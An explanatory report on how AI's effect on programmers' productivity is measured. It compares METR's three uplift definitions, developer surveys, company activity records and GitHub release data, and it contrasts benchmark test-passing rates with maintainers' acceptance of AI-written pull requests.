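In May 2026, METR defined three kinds of uplift to separate these questions. *Uplift on old tasks* is the time it takes to do people's pre-AI work without AI, divided by the time it takes with AI. *Uplift on new tasks* is the same ratio for the work they choose now that AI is available. *Uplift in value* is the value they produce with AI, once they have rearranged their work to suit it, divided by the value they would produce without AI in the same working time.

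METR's example is a software engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests. AI doubles her speed on pull requests but doesn't change her speed on documents.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 4, at 1 hour each | 4, at 1 hour each |
| Pull requests | 4, at 1 hour each | 8, at ½ hour each |

Her old day's work took 8 hours by hand and would take 6 with AI, so the uplift on old tasks is 8 ÷ 6, or +33%. Her new day's work takes 8 hours with AI and would take 12 by hand, so the uplift on new tasks is 12 ÷ 8, or +50%. The uplift in value lies somewhere between, depending on how well extra pull requests can make up for missing documents. METR illustrates this with a simple formula:

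value = √(documents × pull requests)

By this formula, her output rises from √16 = 4 to √32 ≈ 5.66, a gain of 41%.

The three measures differ much more when AI helps more. Suppose a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI. If she still spends half her day on each kind of work, her daily output rises from four documents and 0.8 of a pull request to four of each.

| | Calculation | Uplift |
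|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 8 hours ÷ 4.8 hours | +67% |
| Value | √16 ÷ √3.2 | +124% |
| New tasks | 24 hours ÷ 8 hours | +200% |

If researchers timed this engineer on her old tasks, they would find that AI cut her time by 40%. If they then asked how long her current work would take by hand, she would say three times as long, which means AI cut her time by 67%. The two results differ by 27 percentage points even though her estimate is correct.

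A difference in tasks can't explain the gap of about 40 points in METR's 2025 trial, because the programmers estimated AI's effect on the same tasks that they had timed. It matters for most other comparisons between surveys and trials, especially recent ones. In METR's repeat trial, many developers withheld the tasks they least wanted to do without AI, and they would probably have those tasks in mind when answering a survey.

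### Why value lies in between

The engineer's choices put a lower and an upper limit on how much AI raised the value of her work. In the second example, she could finish her old day's work in 4.8 hours, so in a full day she could do 1.67 times as much of everything. If she prefers a different mix, it must be worth at least 1.67 times her old day's work. Before AI, she could have spent her eight hours producing a third of everything she produces now. She chose her old mix instead, so it was worth at least a third of the new one, and AI at most tripled the value of her work. Economists have long used this argument to compare the cost of living between years when prices change and people buy different things.

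Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove the result for someone who has a fixed amount of time and chooses tasks to maximise an objective such as profit or the number of papers. They also assume that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, but the tenth version of an analysis is rarely as useful as the first. If returns diminish, 1.67 times as much work may be worth only 1.4 times as much, so value can rise by less than the uplift on old tasks.

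The argument also depends on people knowing how much AI helps with each task, which the timed experiments give reason to doubt. METR notes that people divide their time according to the uplift they perceive, which could reverse the order of the three measures.

Suppose an engineer's documents and pull requests are interchangeable, so that only the total number counts, and each takes an hour by hand. AI halves the time for pull requests, but she wrongly thinks it helps only with documents, so she switches to writing only documents, eight a day. The uplift on her old tasks is still 33%. But her new tasks take eight hours with or without AI, so the uplift on them is zero, and she produces no more value than before. If she had known which task AI helped with, she could have written sixteen pull requests a day and doubled her output.

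People probably don't often get it that wrong, since the programmers in the 2025 trial could often tell which of two tasks suited AI better. METR gives other reasons why the order might not hold. Some people use AI on a task mainly to learn how, which slows them down now but benefits them later. There is also no natural way to divide a day's work into tasks.

### Turning lead into gold

The gap between speed and value is greatest for work that nobody would do by hand. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) compares this to a machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Judged by their old purchases, someone who never bought gold would seem to gain nothing. But once they spend 1% of their income on gold, they would need about twice that income to buy the same things at the old prices. They are not twice as rich, because steel and bronze already served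 them quite well.

Cunningham, an economist at METR, uses his own literature reviews as an example. If he spends five minutes a day using ChatGPT for reviews that would take him eight hours by hand, he seems to do sixteen hours' work in an eight-hour day. But he wouldn't otherwise do most of these reviews, so his productivity has risen by much less than a factor of two.

He and Whitfill call such work "Cadillac tasks", because using AI for it is like getting a Cadillac for the price of a Toyota. One of the two began building personal apps with Claude Code once a model could produce a working app on the first try. Earlier tools had already made apps easier to build, but not enough to tempt him.

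He chose not to build the apps with older tools, which limits how much they can be worth to him. Suppose that an app takes 200 hours by hand, 20 with the older tools and one with the new model. These figures are invented, but the reasoning follows Cunningham and Whitfill's. He declined to spend 20 hours on the app, so it is worth less than 20 hours of his time, and the new model has gained him at most 19 hours. A survey based on how long the app would have taken by hand would credit AI with saving 199 hours. Uplift on new tasks can overstate value in this way without limit.

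Cunningham also shows how much depends on when someone's working time is measured. If s is the share of time that a kind of work took up before AI, and AI makes it β times as fast, then

output with AI ÷ output before = ((1 − s) + s × β^(ε−1))^(1/(ε−1))

The elasticity of substitution, ε, describes how readily people shift their work towards whatever has become quicker. When ε = 1, the formula becomes β^s, and people keep spending the same share of their time on each kind of work. The table shows the gain in output when AI makes a tenth of someone's work five times as fast.

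| | 10% of time before AI | 10% of time now |
|---|---|---|
| No substitution (ε = 0) | 9% | 40% |
| Fixed shares of time (ε = 1) | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Strong substitution (ε = 2) | 40% | 9% |

People know how they spend their time now better than how they would spend it without AI, so survey answers belong mostly in the right-hand column. The answer "AI makes a tenth of my work five times as fast" may be true whether the gain is 9% or 40%. Cunningham guesses that people mostly use AI for work that can replace other work, which would put the gain near the lower end.

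Estimates from records of AI use have the same problem. METR (2026) analysed Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff and estimated time savings by factors of about 1.5 to 13, which is again only an upper bound on their gain in productivity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates how long engineers' AI-assisted work would take by hand. It also treats these estimates as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would build less or build something different. Kwa makes a similar adjustment for the volume of code. If programmers who used to spend half their time coding now write eight times as much code of the same quality, the fixed-shares version of the formula gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the output.

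Substitution can also be hard to see when it happens within a broad category of work. Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic estimate that the Claude chatbot raises overall productivity by about 17%, assuming that an 80% time saving on the requests people make also applies to the rest of the same kind of work. But a translator may give Claude the paragraphs it handles well and do the others by hand. She could spend the same share of her day translating and be hardly any faster on most of it. METR therefore thinks the estimate is probably too high.

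### Asking 349 people about speed and value

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and tried to separate speed from value. They included 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR found them through GitHub, university and conference directories, its staff's contacts and the social network X. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. METR paid about 70% of the participants an average of $200. People who finish a long questionnaire about AI tools may well think about them more than their colleagues do, so the results don't describe technical workers in general.

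One question was about speed, and three were about value. The first value question asked how many months the respondent would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many equally skilled copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement. The third asked about a fraction of the value of the respondent's work.

| | Median answer |
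|---|---|
| Speed, early 2026 | 3 times |
| Value, early 2026 (three questions) | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Value, March 2025, from memory | 1.3 times |
| Value, March 2027, forecast | 2.5 times |

METR had predicted that people would report a larger gain in speed than in value, because of task substitution, and was surprised that the difference wasn't larger. It was thinking of people such as academics who now build small websites. If an academic spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would take 30 times as long by hand, the week's work would otherwise take 156 hours. That is a speed uplift of 3.9, even if the website has little value. The results are consistent with people having moved towards such work, but don't prove it. METR suspects that many people think about speed even when asked about value, which would narrow the difference between the answers.

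Answers to the three value questions differed more than METR expected. It had designed the fraction question as the reverse of the one about months, so someone who would have needed two months to match last month's work should answer "half", but the answers to the two questions differed meaningfully. Inverting fractions can distort an average, but it leaves the median person in the middle, so it doesn't explain the difference. METR also expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, because several people have to coordinate, but saw no clear sign of that. The same people's median gain in value ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the wording.

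METR also checked individual answers for contradictions. It removed 10 of the original 359 respondents because their answers contained many, and considered the rest broadly consistent, though only about a third of respondents gave no anomalous answers. The most common anomaly was a division of working time that added up to an impossible total. Filtering the responses more or less strictly didn't change most of the main results, but it could change the median for speed, so the figure of 3 is less reliable than it appears.

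Consistent answers can still be wrong. The respondents' median of 1.3 for March 2025 is close to the speed factor of 1.25 that participants in METR's trial believed they had at about that time, although AI was slowing them down. The match is evidence that the two groups had similar impressions, and METR's respondents may also have been remembering a common opinion of the tools rather than their own work.

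To gauge how much people value AI, METR asked what they would give up to keep it for a month. The median respondent would sacrifice 29% of their salary. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had Claude estimate the salaries, and some respondents offered more than their entire estimated pay. An employee may also gain little personally from work that is worth a lot to the employer.

### METR's staff and the tenfold claims

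METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR offers four possible explanations:

- They know about the 2025 trial and have corrected their estimates towards the truth.
- They know about the trial and have corrected too far.
- Their work differs from other people's.
- They have less freedom to switch to tasks on which AI would add a lot of value.

METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, but the survey can't show which is right because nobody measured what the staff had gained. Response rates could also explain part of the difference. METR's staff were far more likely to respond than strangers who got an email, so the staff sample probably includes more people with no strong feelings about AI. The staff's answers might then be lower because of who responded elsewhere, rather than because of anything the staff know.

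At the other extreme, seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR compared these claims with the respondents' descriptions of their work and, where it could, with the work itself. It found public results for two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. It doubted two others because they credited agents with work that seemed beyond agents' abilities. A fifth appeared to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought this showed greater speed or volume rather than tenfold value. It had too little information to judge the last two.

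This check relied on METR's own impression of what is valuable, and outsiders may not see good work. It still suggests that the most extreme claims deserve little trust, but it gives almost no evidence about the medians, which would barely move if all seven people had answered "twice as much" instead.

### From 68% to 26% in a year

Atlassian, which sells project management software, surveys developers every year. The share who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% in 2025 to 26% in 2026, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026) gives the 2026 figure as 25%. AI models improved considerably over that year, so developers seem to have suddenly stopped overestimating how much time AI saves them.

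The sample changed, however. Atlassian's *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025) describes an online survey of 3,500 people in six countries, half of them managers. The 2026 survey covered just over 1,100 professionals and about 400 leaders. A 42-point fall is too large to be due to chance in groups of that size, but part of it could come from the different mix of people.

It's less clear whether the question stayed the same. In 2025, developers chose from ranges of hours saved, and the 68% combines those who picked 11 to 20 hours (46%), 21 to 30 (19%) and more than 30 (3%). Inside IT describes the threshold for both years as at least ten hours, but the 2025 figure excludes developers who saved exactly ten. It doesn't quote the 2026 question. A small change in the threshold wouldn't explain the fall from 68%, but new answer options or a narrower definition of the time saved might.

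The earlier figure was hard to believe in any case. The 2025 answers imply an average saving of about 11 hours a week, even if everyone saved only the minimum for the range they chose. The same report cites an estimate that developers spend 16% of their time writing code, which is 6.4 hours of a 40-hour week. Even eliminating coding altogether would not have saved most people 11 hours, so much of the saving would have had to come from searching, testing, documentation and other work.

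DX, a company that helps employers measure developers' productivity, reports that developers saved an average of 3.9 hours a week in early 2026, based on data from more than 500 companies. That is consistent with a quarter of developers saving ten hours, but far below what Atlassian's respondents claimed a year earlier. DX's figure rose steadily from July 2025 to June 2026. The two companies studied different people, but this rise makes it more likely that Atlassian's 2025 figure was unusually high than that AI became less useful.

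Atlassian's previous comparison was even weaker. In 2024, it surveyed more than 2,100 developers and managers, and asked the developers how helpful AI tools were in improving productivity, not how many hours they saved. The 2025 report nevertheless presents the 68% as a jump, and states that only 38% of developers had reported saving any time the year before. Atlassian's own chart shows that 38% had found the tools at least moderately helpful, and another 32% slightly helpful.

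The 2026 answers also show how someone can find AI fast without gaining much time. Inside IT reports that 87% of the professionals agreed that AI helped them write and ship code faster, but 65% reported extra work reviewing AI-written code and 72% experienced more friction in their work than before AI. InfoQ, though, reports that 28% noticed clearly less friction. Because the two friction figures add up to 100%, the 72% may include people who noticed no change.

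### What to ask, and whom

Surveys can show what people believe, how those beliefs differ between groups, and how they change when the same people answer the same question again. They can't show whether AI caused the benefit people report. *Developer Perceptions and Adoption in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Looi, 2026) surveyed 147 developers and found that more frequent users of AI reported larger time savings. Using AI more may save more time, but people who think it saves them time also have a reason to use it more.

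Surveys are also one of the few ways to find out what work people would do without AI. Cunningham suggests asking people which tasks they would choose with and without it. He would check their answers by adding an artificial delay to each task, such as several minutes of CAPTCHAs. If people drop a task because of a five-minute delay, it can't have been worth much to them, however long it would take by hand.

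METR's main advice on wording is to define carefully what the question is about and to ask about value rather than speed, though it admits that value is harder for people to think about. Its own value questions produced noticeably different answers, so a researcher who used only one of them would not see how much the result depended on the wording. METR would also shorten its questionnaire, because many respondents found it tiring, and repeat it with the same people. Repeating it would show whether those who forecast a gain of 2.5 times for March 2027 report one then. METR also suggests measuring what AI is worth to people by taking it away from some of them for a month, instead of only asking what they would give up to keep it.

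METR also recommends asking managers, or researchers who study productivity, how much more value employees produce with AI. They are closer to decisions about whether the tools are worth their cost, and METR expects their answers to be better grounded and less biased. Atlassian's 2025 survey gives reason for caution, because 70% of managers reported that generative AI saved their teams more than ten hours a week, almost the same share as developers (68%). If the managers got that impression from their developers, their agreement adds no independent evidence. Managers could provide a better check by comparing what their teams finished before and after they started using AI.

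## Company records of work done and software shipped

Most software companies already keep the records a manager would need to compare a team's output before and after it adopted AI. GitHub logs every change to the code, and issue trackers such as Jira show when a team opened and finished each task. These records cover hundreds of thousands of people doing their ordinary jobs, and nobody has to give up AI to be included. But companies and programmers choose when to adopt AI. Early adopters may differ from the rest, or may adopt it just as they are getting busier, so it's harder to tell what AI caused than it would be in a randomized trial.

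### 718 firms that adopted AI at different times

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed about 300 million work events from 718 firms that are customers of Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking what engineering teams do. The events run from January 2021 to March 2026 and include code changes, Jira tasks and calendar meetings. The data also show when each firm adopted coding assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, and when it adopted agents.

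The researchers used *staggered difference-in-differences*. Suppose one firm adopts agents in January 2025 and another waits until January 2026. During 2025, code output rises by 35% at the first firm and 10% at the second. The second firm's increase suggests that the first firm's output would also have risen by 10% without agents, so the researchers would attribute the other 25 points to the agents. With hundreds of firms and many adoption dates, a single event, such as a good year for the industry, is unlikely to explain the result.

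This method works only if the firms would otherwise have developed in the same way. Chen and Stratton consider that plausible because a firm has to complete security checks, legal approval and a pilot before it buys such tools, and the time this takes has little to do with how fast the firm is growing. The assumption could still fail if, for example, a new head of engineering bought agents and reorganised the teams in the same month. The estimated effect of AI would then include the effect of the reorganisation.

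The version of the paper dated 4 August 2026 gives these effects:

| | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (could be chance) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (could be chance) | +23% |
| Jira tasks and projects finished | Small increase (could be chance) | Small increase (could be chance) |

For agents, the data rule out an increase in finished work of more than 12%. That limit is well below the 30% increase in code, but AI tends to write longer code, so the 23% increase in pull requests is a fairer comparison. The increase in finished work could still be 10%, which most companies would welcome.

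Chen and Stratton found no sign that tasks had grown, which could have explained why firms finished the same number of them. They checked this by using machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, a method that would miss tasks that were simply done better. Firms might also have finished the same number of tasks with fewer people. The data rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but for engineers they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%. The study therefore can't rule out that firms finished the same work with 10% fewer engineers, which would mean 11% more output per engineer.

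The percentages are averages over everyone at a firm, including people who never opened the tool. If only half of the engineers used agents, a 30% average increase would mean about 60% more code from each user. The figures therefore can't be compared with users' own impressions, which the records don't contain.

Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that Chen and Stratton updated their paper on 14 November. The new version covers 445 million events up to August 2026, but only 655 firms.

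### When review becomes the bottleneck

Writing code faster helps a company only as far as the later steps can keep up. Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. They conclude that review had become the bottleneck.

AI can cause this by increasing the amount of code or by lowering its quality, and the paper's model allows for both. More code of the same quality would lengthen the queue, but it wouldn't obviously lead reviewers to request more corrections per change. If anything, busier reviewers would comment less. The extra comments and revisions therefore suggest that the code reaching reviewers had got worse.

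Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the study, adds that requested changes per pull request nearly doubled while pull requests stayed the same size. So larger pull requests don't explain the increase. The summary says stricter approval rules after outages could explain part of it. Reviewers may also look harder at code they suspect an agent wrote.

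The same summary describes a junior engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed. Only one senior engineer could approve changes on the project, and that engineer reviewed the junior's work about once a week. Finishing a change on Tuesday instead of Thursday may therefore not change when it ships.

Review is only one possible explanation. Jellyfish described a preliminary version of the study, which covered 500 companies and also found no significant increase in features shipped. Code quality didn't seem to be suffering at that point. Jellyfish suggested that engineers might be spending the time they saved on testing or tidying up old code, and that cautious firms might be using AI mostly for low-risk maintenance. Either would be a real benefit that a count of new features misses.

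### Five programmers who are right about their speed

*Queue & AI* (2026) opens with an imagined software team that has adopted an AI assistant. The first quarterly report shows more code and more completed tasks, but six months later the review queues are longer and senior engineers spend more time on corrections.

This can happen without anyone misjudging their own work. Suppose five programmers each have 20 hours a week for writing code, and one senior engineer has 20 hours a week for reviewing it. AI makes writing faster, but each change then takes slightly longer to review.

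| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time to write a change | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Changes written per week | 20 | 25 |
| Time to review a change | 50 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Changes the reviewer can handle per week | 24 | 21 |
| Changes shipped per week | 20 | 21 |

Suppose each programmer on a team believes that AI has cut her writing time by 20%, and timing her work confirms it, so her perception gap is zero. The team writes 25% more changes (25 a week instead of 20) but ships only 5% more (21 a week), so the review queue grows by four changes a week. After ten weeks, 40 changes are waiting, and a new one waits almost two weeks for review.

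The programmer's estimate and the company's count are both correct, because the estimate covers one step of one person's work and the count covers what the whole team finishes. A manager would be wrong to add up the programmers' time savings and expect 25% more software, and a programmer would be wrong to answer a question about the team based on her own speed.

A developer can be wrong about her own work if she forgets the corrections. A change that waits two weeks in a queue takes none of her effort during that time, but if it comes back and needs an extra hour of repairs, AI has saved her nothing. An estimate of 20% would then be right only for writing the first draft, not for completing the change.

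Pipeline Mag warns that adding reviewers may address the wrong cause if the real problem is code quality, but in this example it would still help. If the programmers did some of the reviewing, the team would have 120 hours a week for changes that each take 4.95 hours to write and review, so it could ship 24 a week. The team would get most of the benefit of writing code faster, even though each review would still take longer than before.

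### From lines of code to releases

Economists have found the same weakening among individual developers. Mert Demirer of MIT says in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* that he and his colleagues hear of developers doing a day's work in minutes. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub to see how much of the extra work reached a *release*, a version of the software published for others to use.

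The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been about as active a year earlier and had opened a pull request on the corresponding date. They used the earlier year because many developers who appeared not to use AI in 2025 may have been using it privately.

People often take up a new tool just as they start a busy period, which could make any tool seem to increase output. The researchers therefore ran the same comparison for tools without AI. Developers who adopted Docker, which packages software to run the same way on different machines, made 23% more commits in the long run. For AI agents that work under a developer's supervision, the increase was 109%, so busy periods are unlikely to explain most of it.

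The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. "Autocomplete" is the 2022 version of GitHub Copilot. The middle column is calculated with the researchers' model, which is explained below the table.

| | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Supervised agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | (starting point) | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +187% |
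| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% |

Agents that work unsupervised add still more commits and pull requests. Demirer and colleagues add up the effects of all three kinds of tool and get 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. These totals combine different groups of people, since the autocomplete users adopted their tool in 2022 and the agent users adopted theirs in 2025.

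In the model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing and making design decisions. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor A and the human effort stays the same, then

growth factor at the next stage = (θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ is how heavily a stage depends on the output it receives, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, is how easily extra output from the previous stage can make up for limited human effort. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, and using that as A gives a factor of 1.54 for files. Using 1.54 as the new A gives 1.30 for commits, and the rest of the column is calculated the same way.

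The formula fits these five results well, but the researchers chose its two numbers to match them. It also implies that even if AI produced unlimited code, the number of files changed would rise by at most 59% (0.25^(−1/3) ≈ 1.59). Supervised agents raised it by 187%, so Demirer and colleagues conclude that the agents must also help with stages beyond writing lines of code. The researchers expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes over more of the later stages.

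Part of the decline in the table may arise because the figures cover different groups of people. The researchers could calculate a percentage change in releases only for people who had published a release shortly before adopting AI, about 12% of the agent users. If those people were unusually active, AI probably raised their commits by less than 109%, since the increase among the most active quarter of developers was 62%. But even a 62% increase in commits is far larger than the 20% increase in releases.

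Counting releases can also understate progress, because a team that publishes a new version every month may start putting twice as much into each one.

The percentages also give every developer equal weight. If one person goes from 2 commits a week to 4 and another from 50 to 55, the average increase is 55%, but their combined total rises by only 13%. This may be one reason the effect on commits is so much larger here than the 20% Chen and Stratton found for whole firms.

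Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the extra software. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months, a rough measure of use, didn't rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. The apps may be poor, or people may not have had the time or a way to find them.

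A developer could be right that AI let him build an app in a tenth of the time, even if nobody downloads it. The result may reflect task substitution, with people building apps that weren't worth building by hand. App stores also don't include the software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

### Why typing is a poor measure of benefit

Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, compared developers' own accounts with activity logs. They surveyed 62 professional developers, of whom 82.3% said AI had raised their productivity and 56.5% said they spent less time coding. They also analysed two years of logs from 800 users of code editors made by JetBrains, where most of the researchers work. Half of these users had used the company's AI assistant every month from April to October 2024, and the other half had never used it.

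The researchers used typed characters as a stand-in for productivity. From October 2022 to September 2024, the AI users typed on average 587 more characters each month than the month before, compared with 75 more for the others. The AI users' deletions also rose faster, by 102 a month compared with about 8 for the others.

After two years, the AI users' extra typing came to about 13,500 characters a month, or a little over an hour's work at 40 words a minute. That increase doesn't confirm that the 82.3% were right, because the amount people type is a poor measure of the value of their work. A programmer may spend a day finding a fault and then fix it by changing one character, or may type a thousand lines that a colleague later throws away.

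AI makes the number of typed characters an even less informative measure. If a developer accepts a whole function from an assistant instead of typing it, her count should fall. A higher count could mean that she builds more, that she keeps rewriting what the assistant produced, or that she had a busier year. Sergeyuk and colleagues acknowledge that the count leaves out design, debugging and collaboration, and that the AI users were more active in general.

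The comparison group is also doubtful, because people who used ChatGPT in a browser but never opened the JetBrains assistant counted as non-users. There were probably many of them, since 42 of the 62 survey respondents used ChatGPT and only 23 used the JetBrains tool.

Sergeyuk and colleagues attribute the differences between the survey and the logs to people's limited ability to assess themselves. But they recruited the survey respondents separately and didn't compare anyone's answers with that person's own log. In their closest comparison, just over half of the respondents saw no change in how often they switched between tasks or lines of thought, while the AI users in the logs returned to the editor from other windows slightly more often each month. But the survey question was broader than what the logs recorded, because someone can switch windows many times while working on a single problem.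 To detect a perception gap, the researchers would have to ask the people in the logs about something the logs record, such as how often they leave the editor.

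## Code that passes tests but would not be accepted

Passing a project's tests is a better sign of useful work than the number of characters someone typed, and most coding benchmarks depend on it. A score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that engineers selected from the larger SWE-bench benchmark, might suggest that a model can do 60% of such work. METR has twice checked that interpretation by having people review the AI-written code.

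### Eighteen tasks, four passing submissions

For METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks that programmers in METR's productivity trial had already done. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. The tasks had taken the programmers 1.3 hours on average. METR graded the agent's work with tests the programmers had written for each task, without showing the agent those tests.

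The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts, with a confidence interval from 19% to 57%. METR staff then picked one attempt per task at random and had time to read 15 of the resulting pull requests. They judged none of them mergeable.

Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the finding about test-passing code is based on those four. Even if half of all test-passing submissions were mergeable, a random sample of four would include no mergeable ones one time in sixteen. The reviewers worked for METR and didn't maintain either project.

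| Problem | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the main function, the two groups had similar problems. One task was to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. The agent's version passed the tests and worked like the human one, but it was longer, recreated a counting function that the library already had, and lacked adequate tests and documentation.

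Another task was to write a function that performs an operation on each item in a list. The agent's version skipped empty items and returned the list, whereas the human version did neither. The tests didn't cover these differences, and the instructions didn't specify which behaviour was right.

METR staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four passing submissions mergeable, and 42 minutes across all fifteen. This implies an average of about 48 minutes for the ones that failed. The tasks had taken 78 minutes by hand, so repairing even a failed attempt looks quicker than starting from nothing. However, METR calls these estimates very rough, and they may leave out the time needed to instruct the agent and work out what is wrong. Nobody observed the actual repair times, and the programmers in the trial got this kind of estimate wrong.

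The complaint about missing tests has since appeared in a larger study. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 changes that five coding agents had made to test files and found that 80.2% contained weak explicit checks or none. A test without a check runs the code but passes even if the answer is wrong. Banik classified the tests by their wording, a method that may miss checks made indirectly. Still, a reviewer can't assume that tests added by an agent check much.

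### Four maintainers and 296 changes

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 problems. The researchers were Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They recruited the maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (which produces documentation) and one from pytest (which runs tests).

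The changes came from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newest of these dates from September 2025. The problems were small, and the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average.

The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood when each problem was open. They accepted each change or requested corrections, gave a main reason for any refusal, and rated how close the change was to being mergeable. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other reviewers rated their work highly.

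The researchers made some allowances for the agents by deleting leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. In the August study, missing tests had counted against every passing submission. The projects' usual automatic checks didn't run on the old copies, so the researchers told the maintainers the changes had passed a set of tests.

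The researchers didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a change. Some maintainers may have guessed, since AI-written code has recognisable patterns and the projects had already merged the human changes. Hiding the source was still worthwhile, because reviewers may treat a change differently if they know a model wrote it.

GitHub records suggest that maintainers may be less willing to accept code when they know an AI agent helped write it. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compares agents' and humans' pull requests for code that sets up servers and networks. Maintainers merged 87.4% of the agents' pull requests when nobody had disclosed the agent's role and 76.3% when someone had, compared with 78.9% of the humans' pull requests. Prejudice could explain the difference between the agents' two figures, but so could differences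 between the projects or the people using the agents.

METR counted any change that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. To check this assumption, the maintainers also reviewed 31 failing changes, which covered 27 problems. A valid fix had failed the tests on only one of those problems. This check is weak because the researchers didn't pick the changes at random.

### Turning 34% into 50%

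Maintainers can reject code because they are inconsistent or unusually strict, and a study of AI-written code alone couldn't distinguish those rejections from rejections of bad code. The researchers therefore included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 32 of them (about 68%).

The researchers used this figure as a baseline:

adjusted acceptance = share of AI changes accepted ÷ share of human changes accepted

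If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes and 68% of human changes that were good enough to merge, the model's adjusted figure is 34 ÷ 68 = 50%, meaning its changes are accepted half as often as the human ones. The test scores need no adjustment because all of the human changes pass the tests.

After the adjustment, test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than acceptance rates (standard error 2.7). Without it, the difference was 34.9 points (standard error 2.2). The approximate averages below follow from these two differences.

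| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 58% | 23% | 35 points |
| Adjusted | 58% | 33% | 24 points |

Maintainers accepted about 39% of the test-passing AI changes (23 ÷ 58), compared with 68% of the human ones. METR says that, after adjustment, roughly half of the test-passing AI changes were unfit to merge, but the share is nearer four in ten based on the averages.

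The adjustment assumes that reviewers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. For example, maintainers might accept 34 of 100 changes. If they accept 68% of good changes and no bad ones, 50 of the 100 were good. If they also accept 10% of bad ones, only about 41 were good, and the adjusted figures would overstate the models' performance.

The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from 47 changes. Its confidence interval runs from roughly 55% to 81%, so a raw acceptance rate of 34% could be anywhere from 42% to 62% after adjustment. The published error margins don't include this uncertainty. Even with a baseline of 55%, the average adjusted acceptance rate would still be about 16 points below the test score.

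About a third of the gap came from AI changes that the maintainers considered nearly ready to merge, and the rest came from changes that needed more work. The maintainers rated how close each change was to being mergeable, and the human changes averaged 90%. When METR counted an AI change as a success if it was rated above 80%, the unadjusted gap fell from 35 points to 24.

### Why maintainers said no

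The maintainers rejected some code for poor style, some because it damaged other parts of the project, and some because it did not fix the problem at all. In the last case, the tests had missed a bug, which is worse for a benchmark than letting through code that works but is untidy.

The models failed in different ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also judged that more of its test-passing changes didn't properly fix the problem. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's changes barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. More of them passed the tests, but maintainers rejected many for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

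METR also converted the results into *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long they take a person.

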